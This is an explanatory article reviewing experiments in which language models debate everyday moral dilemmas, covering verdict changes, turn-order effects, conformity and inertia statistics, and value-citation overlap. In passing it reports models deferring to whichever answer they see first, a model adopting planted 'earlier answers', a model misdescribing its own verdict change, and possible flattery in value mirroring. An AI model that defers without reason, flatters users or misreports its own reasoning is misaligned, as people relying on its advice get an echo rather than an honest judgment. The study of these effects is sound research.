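# How language models' stated values shift when they debate one another

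## What is measured when models debate values

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers and developers now often have several models work on the same question. Each model answers, reads the others' answers, and can then revise its own. Anyone can check whether revising helped with an arithmetic problem, but there is no answer key for who was at fault in a family quarrel or whether abortion should be legal. Models often revise their answers to those questions too.

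In most of these experiments, a debate is an exchange of several turns in which models see each other's answers and may change their own. Some experimenters tell the models to win, while others tell them to look for common ground. Interest in these debates is partly practical. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) lists arbitration, mental health support and dispute resolution among the uses that developers are already exploring for groups of models. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and newer models have since replaced nearly all of those tested, so each number describes only the model that produced it.

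A model's prompt is the text it receives. The system prompt gives standing instructions before the conversation starts. In a debate, it typically lists the allowed verdicts and tells the model whether to prioritize being right or agreeing. The conversation context is all the text the model can draw on when writing its next answer, including the system prompt, the earlier turns and the other models' replies. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a debate. Any change in its answers therefore comes from the text in the context or from chance in how the model picks its words.

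### Reading a value from an answer

Researchers cannot look up a model's opinions directly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) treats values as hidden positions behind a model's responses, and stances as the support, neutrality or opposition visible in a given reply. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise infers values from observable behaviour. The debate experiments measure elicited values, meaning the values a model expresses when asked, and record them in one of three forms.

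The simplest measure is a verdict, a choice from a fixed list. Sachdeva and van Nuenen took their list from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The model can blame the writer, clear the writer, blame everyone, blame nobody, or ask for more information. Verdicts are easy to count but coarse, because a model can give the same verdict even after losing most of its confidence in it.

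A numerical rating detects smaller shifts. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had two models discuss statements such as "Climate change is an important issue to address" and rated each model's agreement from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of using the single number it wrote. A model split evenly between +1 and +2 therefore scores 1.5. They also asked every question a second time with the statement negated, because some models tend to agree with whatever they read, and agreement with both versions mostly reflects that tendency. After each measurement they deleted the question from the context, so that answering it could not influence the rest of the discussion.

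Finally, researchers record which values a model cites in its reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen listed 48 values that suit everyday quarrels, such as personal autonomy or honest communication, and had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tag each explanation with up to five. They compared two explanations by value similarity (the Jaccard index), which is the number of values that appear in both divided by the number of distinct values that appear in either. If one explanation is tagged with honesty, autonomy and fairness and the other with honesty, autonomy and empathy, they share two of four values, so the similarity is 0.5.

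This is the least reliable of the measures. When a human tagged 100 of the same explanations, the human's tags and Gemini's had an average similarity of only 0.53, so two readers of the same text differed about as much as the two answers in the example. That much disagreement probably makes the measure unreliable for any single debate, though averages over a thousand debates can still be informative.

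All of these are things a model states, and a model may not act on the values it states. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences from revealed ones, which show in actual choices, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models answered a standard psychological questionnaire about values, then chose between courses of action in 3,000 situations drawn from requests for advice on Reddit. Their stated values correlated with the values behind their choices at about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.4, for the 47 people who took the same two tests.

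Debate can also shift a model's stated values and its behaviour by different amounts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions. Before and after the debates, they asked each model for its position and gave it a task in which its choice of action implied one. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9% and its behaviour in 40.0%. GPT-5 therefore looks more than twice as changeable as Claude when measured by stated position, but about equally changeable when measured by behaviour. Stated values are still worth studying even where they fail to predict action, because someone who asks a model for moral advice receives only its stated verdict.

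### What the debate is for

Two older lines of research use "debate" in a different sense. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI agents argue for competing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An agent that switches to a new argument halfway through concedes the debate. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges that this is unnatural compared with human discussion, where both sides learn as they go.

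Du, Li and colleagues (2023) designed the debates in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* to get the agents to revise their answers. Several copies of one model answered a question separately, then each read the others' answers and wrote a new one. With three copies and two rounds, debate raised the score of a 2023 version of ChatGPT on arithmetic problems from 67.0% to 81.8%. A majority vote among separate answers reached only 69.0%, so reading the other answers seemed to help.

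Later results for both purposes are mixed. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites several evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat one well-prompted model or repeated independent answers. Debate helped a judge when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not, but helped less consistently in other cases.

A debate about values has no judge and no answer key. Irving and colleagues could count a change of position as a loss, and Du and colleagues could check whether it corrected a mistake. When a model changes its mind about who wronged whom, the experimenter can record the change but not whether the model lost the argument, corrected a mistake, or did neither.

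### Two ways to take turns

Suppose a man skips his sister's wedding to take an exam and asks two models whether he was wrong. Without debating each other, model A would blame him and model B would not.

In a synchronous debate, both models answer without seeing each other's response. Suppose A writes "at fault" and B writes "not at fault". The experimenter then shows each model the other's verdict and explanation and asks both again. If only B switches, the debate ends in agreement, but if both switch, they still disagree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen stopped each debate when the verdicts matched or after four rounds.

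In a round-robin debate, the models answer in turn, so the second model reads the first one's verdict before giving its own. If the first model blames the man in a dilemma and the second agrees, the transcript doesn't show whether the second would have blamed him on its own. First-round agreement is therefore weak evidence of a shared view, though it is good evidence in a synchronous debate, where the models give their first verdicts without seeing each other's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested both procedures on 1,000 Reddit dilemmas and found that the same models behaved quite differently under each.

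### Value drift

Value drift is a change in the values a model expresses in the course of a conversation, or a series of them, while its weights stay as they were. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, produced it on purpose. They placed answers slanted for or against a value in a model's context, had another model score the reply from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed that value, and fitted a straight line:

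*y = βx + c*

Here *x* is the average score of the answers the model read, *y* is the score of its own answer, and *c* is a constant. The slope *β* measures the influence of the answers it read. Averaged over 56 values, *β* was 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B, so a one-point rise in *x* went with a rise in *y* of about 0.6 points for Gemma and 0.3 points for Llama.

Bhatia and colleagues also use the term "value drift", but for changes caused by training. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on real chatbot conversations, the probability that it would take a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Because training changes the model's weights, this kind of drift carries over into every later conversation. Drift in a debate lasts only while the text that caused it stays in the context, unless someone saves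 a summary and feeds it back in.

Measuring drift also requires checking that a model expresses its assigned values at the start. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave three models about 1,200 personas, or characters to play, with values taken from an international survey. Each persona then held a series of conversations with others. About half failed to express their assigned values in the first two conversations, and only 2 to 7% drifted afterwards. If the experimenters had compared only the assigned and final values, they would have attributed the early failures to the effects of conversation.

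A model's stated values can also drift without anyone pressing it to change them. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes conversations in which a model expresses a value strongly in its first turn and increasingly mildly in later turns, although nobody has instructed it to favour any value.

### Four ways a debate can end

Two debaters, A and B, might start at −1 and +1 on the scale from −2 to +2. Four simple endings show why a single number cannot describe what happened.

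| | A | B | Gap between them | Average position | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both move to the middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both move to one extreme | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| They split into opposed camps | −2 | +2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither moves | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Convergence means that the gap between the debaters' positions shrinks, whether they meet at 0 or at +2. If an experimenter reports only the gap, readers can't tell whether the pair compromised or became extreme. The average position distinguishes these outcomes, but it doesn't show when debaters split into opposing camps, because −2 and +2 average to 0, the same as at the start.

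Researchers use the word "polarisation" both for the joint move to +2 and for the split. In political science it usually means division into opposed camps. In social psychology, "group polarisation" means that a group becomes more extreme together after discussion, classically when its members all leaned the same way beforehand. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) warns that group polarisation is a shift toward one pole, not a divergence toward two. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of how opinions spread, avoids the ambiguity by calling the joint outcome "extreme consensus", which counts as highly extreme and minimally polarised.

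The joint move to +2 is also the hardest ending to explain by compromise. In the oldest models of opinion change, each participant takes a weighted average of its own position and the other's:

*new A = (1 − w) × A + w × B*

with *w* between 0 and 1, and the same rule for B. If *w* is a quarter, the debaters go from −1 and +1 to −0.5 and +0.5, then to −0.25 and +0.25, and on toward 0. Unequal weights can pull the meeting point to one side, but never beyond −1 or +1. A pair that ends at +2 has done something other than split the difference. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, saw real debates leave the starting range in this way, although on medical diagnoses and not on values: groups of Llama 3.1 70B often ended up more confident in the right disease than any member had been at the start.

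### Why a model revises

In the wedding example, B might switch to "at fault" after reading A's answer for several reasons. A may have given B a good reason to switch, such as pointing out that the man could have moved his exam, which B had overlooked. B may instead have deferred to A, in which case it would have switched on seeing A's verdict without any explanation. Du and colleagues found their models "relatively 'agreeable'" and suspected that the cause was training models to follow instructions and please human raters. The switch may also be noise, because a model usually picks each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently the second time. If B was close to undecided, it might have written "at fault" one time in three anyway. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once and acknowledge that individual dilemmas might come out differently in a repeat.

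The causes can mix within a single revision and are rarely distinguishable in the transcript. A model that defers can still write a paragraph of reasons, and Qian notes that a model's explanation need not reveal what influenced its answer. Expressions of agreement are no more reliable. In Qian's debates, models released in 2026 declared strong agreement in at least 70% of replies when the instructions were friendly and in under 20% when they were hostile. Yet over whole debates, the models kept their original answer in more than 90% of comparisons.

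The number of changed verdicts also isn't enough to determine why a model changed them. Suppose a model abandons its first verdict in 30 out of 100 dilemmas when it debates another model. If it also changes 25 verdicts when simply asked to think again, without seeing another model's answer, its partner may have had little effect. If it changes only two, the partner probably had a large effect, but we still wouldn't know whether the cause was its arguments or its mere presence.

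## Which models change their verdict on everyday dilemmas, and why turn order matters

Sachdeva and van Nuenen had three models debate everyday dilemmas. One model hardly ever changed its verdict in synchronous debates but readily conformed to the others in round-robin debates on the same dilemmas. The main runs used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash (GPT, Claude and Gemini for short). Sachdeva and van Nuenen posted the study in October 2025 as *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, then revised it in 2026 under its present title, with more models and checks.

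### The dilemmas and the rules

The posts came from the forum "Am I the Asshole" and dated from the first three months of 2025, late enough that the models had probably not met them in training. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272, dropped deleted and very short ones, and cut passages that writers had added after posting. For each remaining post they took up to 100 comments, sorted them by verdict, and measured how much the commenters disagreed, using entropy:

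*H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅)*

Here *p₁* to *p₅* are the shares of commenters who chose each of the five verdicts. Entropy is zero when every commenter gives the same verdict and highest when they split evenly across all five. The test set is the 1,000 posts with the highest entropy, so the models would probably have agreed with each other more often on a typical post.

Each model had to give exactly one verdict and defend it in at most two paragraphs. After the first round, it also had to respond to its partner's points. Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models that consensus was desirable, but that the correct verdict was "the number one priority" and they should not switch to an incorrect one just to agree. That instruction is awkward for dilemmas with no established correct verdict, and a model can follow it by never changing its verdict.

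### When both models answer at once

In the synchronous debates, most pairs agreed before either model had seen the other's answer.

| Pair | Agreed in round one | Agreed later | Still disagreed after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% |

The last row, as first posted, adds up to 103%, so at least one of its figures is wrong. Claude and Gemini initially disagreed on about 47% or 50% of the dilemmas, depending on which figure is wrong.

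GPT rarely changed its verdict once a dispute had begun. It did so in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while the other two models had rates between 28% and 41%. These rates are based on all 1,000 dilemmas, including those where the pair agreed immediately and had no second round in which to change. Dividing by only the disputed dilemmas better shows how a model responded to disagreement.

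| Debate | Model | Changed, share of all dilemmas | Changed, share of disputed dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | Claude | 28.2% | 83% |
| Claude and GPT | GPT | 3.1% | 9% |
| GPT and Gemini | GPT | 0.6% | 1% |
| GPT and Gemini | Gemini | 41.2% | 89% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude | 34.1% | 68–73% |
| Claude and Gemini | Gemini | 33.3% | 67–71% |

The recalculation widens the gap between GPT and the others and reverses one comparison. By the published rates, Claude changed its verdict more often when debating Gemini than when debating GPT, because it disagreed with Gemini on more dilemmas. On disputed dilemmas alone, it changed more often with GPT.

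A model that changed its verdict did not always end up agreeing with its partner. Gemini changed its verdict in 412 of its debates with GPT, but only 290 of those debates ended in a late agreement, so in at least 122 dilemmas Gemini changed its verdict and the pair still deadlocked. This can easily happen because there are five possible verdicts. For example, a model can switch from blaming the writer to blaming everyone while its partner continues to clear the writer.

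The models also differed widely in their initial verdicts. In the first round, GPT cleared the writer in roughly 80 to 85% of dilemmas, Claude in 55% and Gemini in just over half. Gemini blamed the writer in about a third of dilemmas, and GPT in about 4%. Because GPT rarely changed its verdict, the final verdicts in its debates largely resembled its initial ones. When Claude debated GPT, its most common switches were from blaming everyone, or nobody, to clearing the writer. Gemini's most common switch against GPT was a complete reversal, from blaming the writer to clearing the writer. Someone who consulted GPT and Gemini together would mostly have received GPT's opinion, so the two models' agreement would have been weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

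### Speaking second

Sachdeva and van Nuenen then ran the same pairs in round-robin debates, in both orders. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke before GPT, compared with 40% when GPT spoke before Claude.

Claude and GPT agreed on about 66% of dilemmas when they answered independently, and on nearly 90% when GPT read Claude's answer first. If GPT's own leanings were the same under both procedures, it must have adopted Claude's verdict on roughly 70% of the dilemmas they would otherwise have disagreed on (24 of every 34). In the synchronous debates, where GPT read Claude's answer after giving its own, it changed its verdict in 9% of disputes.

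The quality of Claude's arguments doesn't easily explain this. Under both procedures, GPT read Claude's opening verdict and a two-paragraph defence of it. If the defence had persuaded GPT, it should have had a similar effect in both. The obvious difference is whether GPT had already committed to an answer when it read Claude's.

Gemini behaved much like GPT. When it spoke second, about 90% of debates ended in one round, whichever model went first. But when the models answered independently, Gemini agreed with each of the others on only slightly more than half of the dilemmas.

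The 40% figure is the more surprising of the two. If Claude had ignored GPT's verdict, the two models should still have agreed on about 66% of the dilemmas, as they did when neither could see the other's answer. Instead, Claude disagreed with GPT more often after reading its answer. The round-robin instructions, which include each model's place in the order, may have shifted GPT's opening verdicts, or Claude may tend to find fault with answers it is shown. The published results don't establish either explanation.

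With all three models in the round-robin, nearly every debate ended in consensus, and the speaking order influenced which verdict the models agreed on. When GPT spoke first and Claude spoke last, the group found the writer not at fault in over 70% of dilemmas. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

One of the debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen print in full concerns a British man who refuses to spend his savings on taking his girlfriend to Disneyland in Florida. In the first round, Gemini judged him not at fault, Claude then blamed nobody, and GPT, speaking third, agreed with Claude. Gemini kept its verdict in the second round, blamed both partners in the third, and blamed nobody in the fourth, which ended the debate. Gemini described this last change as "reverting", though it had never given that verdict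 before, so a model's account of how its verdict changed can be wrong even about what is in the transcript.

### Inertia and conformity in one equation

To put all the debates on one footing, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a multinomial logistic model, a standard statistical method for choices among several options. It gives every verdict *v* a score, for a given model *m*, dilemma *d* and round:

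*score(v) = θ(m, v) + φ(d, v) + α(m) × repeat(v) + γ_prev(m) × n_prev(v) + γ_within(m) × n_within(v)*

- *θ(m, v)* is the model's general taste for a verdict, such as GPT's habit of clearing the writer.
- *φ(d, v)* is the pull of the dilemma itself. A post about an obvious wrong raises the score of "at fault" for every model.
- *repeat(v)* is 1 if the model gave verdict *v* in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so *α(m)* measures inertia.
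- *n_prev(v)* counts how often verdict *v* has come up in earlier rounds, and *γ_prev(m)* measures how strongly the model conforms to those verdicts.
- *n_within(v)* counts the models that have already given verdict *v* in the current round, and *γ_within(m)* measures conformity to them. In a synchronous debate this count is always zero.

The probability of a verdict is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the five verdicts' scores. Raising *e* to a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which that term multiplies the odds of a verdict. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The table gives each coefficient with its odds ratio in brackets.

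| Model | Inertia (α) | Conformity to earlier rounds (γ_prev) | Conformity within the round (γ_within) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.11 (8.27) | 0.26 (1.29) | 2.16 (8.68) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.50 (4.49) | 0.38 (1.47) | 0.05 (1.05) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.04 (2.83) | 0.01 (1.01) | 1.65 (5.21) |

These estimates come from the 2025 text. The 2026 revision reports GPT's two large ratios as 8.31 and 9.20, which are close enough that the interpretation doesn't change.

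GPT is the most inertial of the three models and also the most conforming within a round. These two tendencies mostly apply at different moments. In the case of the man who skipped his sister's wedding for an exam, suppose that only two verdicts are allowed and that GPT on its own favours "not at fault" by 3 to 1. The two ratios are rounded here to 8 and 9.

In a round-robin debate, Claude speaks first and blames the man. GPT has no earlier verdict to repeat, so inertia doesn't affect its answer. Claude's verdict multiplies the odds that GPT answers "at fault" by 9, from 1:3 to 9:3, which raises the probability from 25% to 75%.

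In a synchronous debate, GPT has already answered "not at fault" by the time it reads Claude's verdict. Inertia multiplies the odds that GPT repeats its answer by 8, from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1. Claude's verdict comes from an earlier round, so it divides those odds by only 1.29, to about 19 to 1. GPT therefore blames the man with a probability of about 5%.

Both terms apply together if a round-robin debate reaches its second round. Claude blames the man again, GPT has its own earlier verdict to repeat, and the factors of 8 and 9 nearly cancel. GPT then keeps its verdict about two times in three. A simpler description that might cover all of this is that GPT tends to stay with whichever verdict appeared first in its context. The debate procedure determines whose verdict that is.

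Oddly, Gemini changed its verdict in nearly nine out of ten disputes with GPT, yet its conformity to earlier rounds was indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, this means that in the synchronous debates Gemini readily gave up its own answers but wasn't especially drawn to its partner's. Much of its movement may have come from instability that debating GPT revealed but didn't cause.

The inertia column may overstate how much a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. The equation has a term for each model's general tendencies and one for each dilemma, but none for a particular model's view of a particular dilemma. If GPT would clear the man at the wedding whenever it was asked, it will give that verdict in every round, and the repetition will show up as inertia even though the earlier answer had no effect. The solo reruns that Sachdeva and van Nuenen added in 2026 offer some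 evidence on this, but a more direct way to separate a stable view from the effect of an earlier answer is to plant an answer that the model never gave.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) used 78 moral dilemmas to test whether a model would change its view if told that it had previously given an answer it had not in fact favoured. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position to its original one in about 90% of trials, compared with 17% when the researchers attributed the same kind of position to another AI. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, adopted its supposed earlier answer in only 12% of trials. GPT-4.1 fell between the two, and its inertia could come from following the record of what it had said, as GPT-4o did, or from keeping the view it would have given anyway, as GPT-5.4 mostly did.

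Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared several versions of their equation by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms, with lower scores better. The version with only tastes and dilemmas scored 92,233. Adding inertia lowered the score to 85,263, and giving each model its own two conformity terms lowered it to 77,734. Allowing inertia and conformity to reinforce each other lowered it further, to 75,640. In that last version, GPT is still the most inertial and the most conforming model. A partner's contrary verdict in the same round still has almost no effect on Claude, but one that matches the verdict Claude already held multiplies the odds of Claude repeating it by about 12.

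### Telling the models to agree

Synchronous debate produced the least conformity, so Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested whether different instructions could make the models more willing to change their verdicts. Their "balanced" prompt made consensus and correctness equally important, and it allowed models to change a verdict to reach agreement as long as the new one was not blatantly wrong. This prompt affected GPT most. The rate at which GPT changed its verdict rose fivefold against Claude and eighteenfold against Gemini, to roughly 15% and 11% of all dilemmas, though it still changed its verdict much less often than either partner. They also ran an "adversarial" prompt. The table shows the share of dilemmas on which each pair never agreed.

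| Pair | Original prompt | Balanced prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen concluded from the balanced runs that consensus had not risen substantially. In the abstract of a workshop version, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, they went further and wrote that prompting for flexibility often made the models diverge. Their figures support that for one pair at most. Deadlock fell by more than half between GPT and Gemini, and by a third between Claude and GPT. It rose only between Claude and Gemini, by 1.4 points, which is well within chance over 1,000 dilemmas.

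The paper's explanation for the missing consensus is that two models answering at once can swap positions, each adopting the verdict the other has just dropped. This requires both models to change their verdicts readily, as Claude and Gemini do. It doesn't fit debates involving GPT, which usually failed to reach consensus because one side wouldn't change its verdict. Making GPT more flexible removed that obstacle, and more of the debates ended in agreement.

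The adversarial prompt increased deadlock for every pair of models. Between Claude and GPT, the rate ranged from 6% to 18% when only the instructions changed, so deadlock rates depend on the prompt as well as the models.

### Other models, and newer ones

The 2026 revision added DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-thinking mode. The model cleared the writer in about 91% of dilemmas, whichever model it was debating, and blamed the writer in under 3%. It favored the writer more strongly than GPT did, even though the posts were selected because human commenters disagreed about them. GPT and DeepSeek would agree on most of these dilemmas without any debate, so agreement between them is poor evidence that either influenced the other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in synchronous debates. They did not report round-robin runs for Llama, so the effect of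 turn order on those models is unknown.

Each experiment was run only once, and GPT's opening verdicts give some idea of how much that could matter. GPT cleared the writer in 78.8% of dilemmas when its partner was Claude and in 84.9% when its partner was Gemini, before it had read anything from either. That six-point gap is more than chance should produce over 1,000 dilemmas. It is far too small to explain the difference between 9% and 70%, but it is a good reason not to draw conclusions from differences of a few points.

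The three main models are also out of date, and they answered without the extended reasoning that many newer models do first. Reasoning alone does not seem to make moral verdicts stable, judging by two studies that did not involve debate. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verdicts of four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still shifted substantially with how the experimenters posed the question. One of the four, QwQ-32B, changed 26.9% of its verdicts after surface-level edits. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five newer models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking switched off and on. With it off, all five agreed on 79 of 100 scenarios. With it on, one model differed from the other four in four of those 79 scenarios.

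Nobody seems to have rerun the Reddit debates with 2026 models. Several 2026 experiments test parts of the result, and the turn-order finding holds up fairly well, though mostly on other kinds of questions.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model into four-round round-robin debates on 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics. They first recorded what each model answered alone, which has to be estimated for Claude and GPT. When the two sides started with different answers and the group settled on one of them, the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. These are averages over ten pairings drawn from seven models, of which Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate on its own. Instructing the stronger model to be less agreeable raised its share by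 about 10 points when it spoke last, half as much as moving it to the front.

Xu and colleagues found that speaking last put the stronger model at a greater disadvantage when the two sides were close in ability. On a moral dilemma, neither side has a measurable advantage in ability, so order might matter even more, though this is a guess. Xu and colleagues' averages may also hide differences between models like those between GPT and Claude. Claude's first-round answers barely responded to the verdict it saw.

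The agent that speaks first has an advantage even when the second arrives with a fixed position. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) assigned two agents opposite sides of a controversial topic and told each to convince the other. The agent that started won between 58% and 69% of debates across three open models. It won more than half whether it argued for or against, so the advantage can't come from one side having the easier case. This complicates the explanation from commitment, since speaking first should not have helped here if it worked only on partners that had not yet made up their minds. Early speakers can also influence later ones without addressing them directly. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 100 agents rated a film one after another, each seeing only the average so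 far, and the later ratings anchored on the earlier ones.

Newer models also show some of GPT's reluctance to change its answer. Wang and Koch had a model judge a dilemma on a seven-point scale and then read arguments from three copies of itself, each with an assigned position. When two of the three argued against its first answer, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max all became more confident in that answer. When all three argued against it, the probability GPT-5.4 put on its first answer fell by 0.38 on average. Qwen-3.7-Max's fell by 0.13, while GPT-5.4-mini's still rose by 0.25.

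A single partner who disagrees also counts as unanimous opposition, so it isn't clear which of these results better predicts how GPT-5.4 would have done in GPT-4.1's place against Claude. In all of these trials, the model gave its own answer before reading anyone else's, so it is still unknown whether GPT-5.4 would defer as readily as GPT-4.1 did when speaking second.

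## Which values the models cite, and which they take from each other

Two models can find the same person blameless for different reasons. One might excuse a man who skipped his sister's wedding because his career is his own business, and another because his sister had been cruel to him. Sachdeva and van Nuenen coded the explanations in their debates as well as the verdicts, and found that models that came to agree about blame also cited the same values to a fair extent. It is much less clear that the shared values produced the agreement, because a model that changes its verdict also has to write a new justification.

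### A list drawn from Claude's conversations

The list of values began with *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgment more than fact and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values in Claude's replies. They sorted the resulting 3,307 values into 266 groups (Sachdeva and van Nuenen count 276) and then into broader families.

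The most common values were helpfulness and professionalism, each present in about 23% of the conversations. These describe a good assistant but help little in deciding who wronged whom, so Sachdeva and van Nuenen, together with three language models, sorted the groups of values into moral, epistemic, aesthetic and instrumental. They kept the 110 groups that at least four of the five judges called moral. After trial runs on 100 dilemmas, they cut and merged these by hand, leaving 48.

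Some of the 48 values are similar. "Empathy and understanding", "Emotional safety and support" and "Supportive and caring relationships" are separate entries, but a sentence about comforting an upset sister could fit any of them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the coder. If it gave two explanations five tags each, the maximum, and they share *k* of them, they contain 10 − *k* distinct values between them, so

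*similarity = k / (10 − k)*

Two sets of five values that share three score 3/7, or 0.43, and two that share four score 4/6, or 0.67. If every value on the list were equally likely to be drawn, two random sets of five would average about 0.06. Real explanations overlap more than that by chance because some values are cited very often.

A tag shows that a model cited a value, but not which side the model used it to support. In the Disneyland debate, Gemini blamed the girlfriend for not "respecting each other's boundaries", while GPT defended her ultimatum as "a form of personal boundary". A coder could reasonably give both answers the tag "Consent and personal boundaries" and count the disagreement as a shared value. Other coding schemes, such as the one in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), mark whether a text endorses a value, discourages it or discusses it neutrally.

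### What each model cited

GPT cited personal autonomy, honest communication, and consent and personal boundaries more often than its partners did. Claude favoured constructive dialogue, reconciliation and emotional intelligence, and Gemini also leaned toward empathetic communication. GPT differed more from Gemini than from Claude. The share of messages citing consent and personal boundaries was roughly 17 percentage points higher for GPT than for Gemini.

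These profiles partly reflect the verdicts. GPT usually cleared the writer, and the natural way to clear someone who refused a request is to say they had a right to refuse. Gemini blamed the writer far more often, and blame is easier to express as a failure of understanding. The comparison pools messages across all verdicts, so it cannot show whether GPT would still cite autonomy more than Gemini when both clear the same person.

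### Whether shared values explain the agreement

The models' explanations overlapped more in rounds where their verdicts matched. The last two columns of the table show how this overlap changed from the first round to the last in debates that began with a disagreement.

| Pair | Same verdict | Different verdicts | Debates that reached consensus | Debates that deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.345 to 0.453 (+31%) | 0.286 to 0.304 (+6%) |
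| Claude and Gemini | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.268 to 0.431 (+61%) | 0.269 to 0.305 (+13%) |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.274 to 0.418 (+53%) | 0.229 to 0.270 (+18%) |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarise the increases as 30 to 60% with consensus and 6 to 17% without it. Converted back with the formula, the increases with consensus amount to only between a half and one extra shared value. Claude and Gemini, for example, went from about two shared values out of five to about three.

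Agreement reached through debate did not bring more overlap in values than agreement reached independently, so the overlap can't be explained entirely by models settling their disputes through common values. Most matching verdicts came in the first round, before either model had read anything from the other. Excluding later agreements, the average similarity was about 0.50 for Claude and GPT and 0.42 for GPT and Gemini. When the same pairs agreed through debate, their similarity ended at 0.45 and 0.42. Deadlocked debates also finished close to the usual similarity for differing verdicts. Whether the verdicts match predicts the overlap fairly well, with or without debate.

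If shared values help a pair reach consensus, pairs that started with more overlap should have resolved their disputes more often. Both pairs involving GPT show a small difference in that direction (0.345 against 0.286 with Claude, and 0.274 against 0.229 with Gemini), while Claude and Gemini show none. The small difference may instead reflect how close the models' positions were at the start. A model that blames everyone and a model that blames only the writer already agree that the writer is at fault, so their values overlap more and they have less disagreement to resolve.

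A change of verdict could also lead a model to cite different values. Suppose a model first blames the man at the wedding and cites family bonds. If it switches to "not at fault", whether through deference, chance or something else, it now has to defend him, and personal autonomy and achievement are the obvious values to cite. Its partner, which cleared him from the start, probably cited them already, so the overlap between the two models' values goes up even if the partner's values didn't cause the switch.

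The coding procedure could add to this effect. Each explanation had its verdict stated at the top, and the prompt described the text as assigning a verdict. A coder that associates clearing someone with autonomy could tag autonomy on little evidence. Deleting the verdict line would be an easy way to test this, though the reasons would often reveal the verdict anyway.

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary conversations with people. Claude expressed the same value as the person 20.1% of the time when it supported that value, and 1.2% of the time when it strongly resisted. Much of that resistance concerned requests for harmful content, which explains some of the gap. But models do seem to normally use the vocabulary of whoever they agree with, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or flattery.

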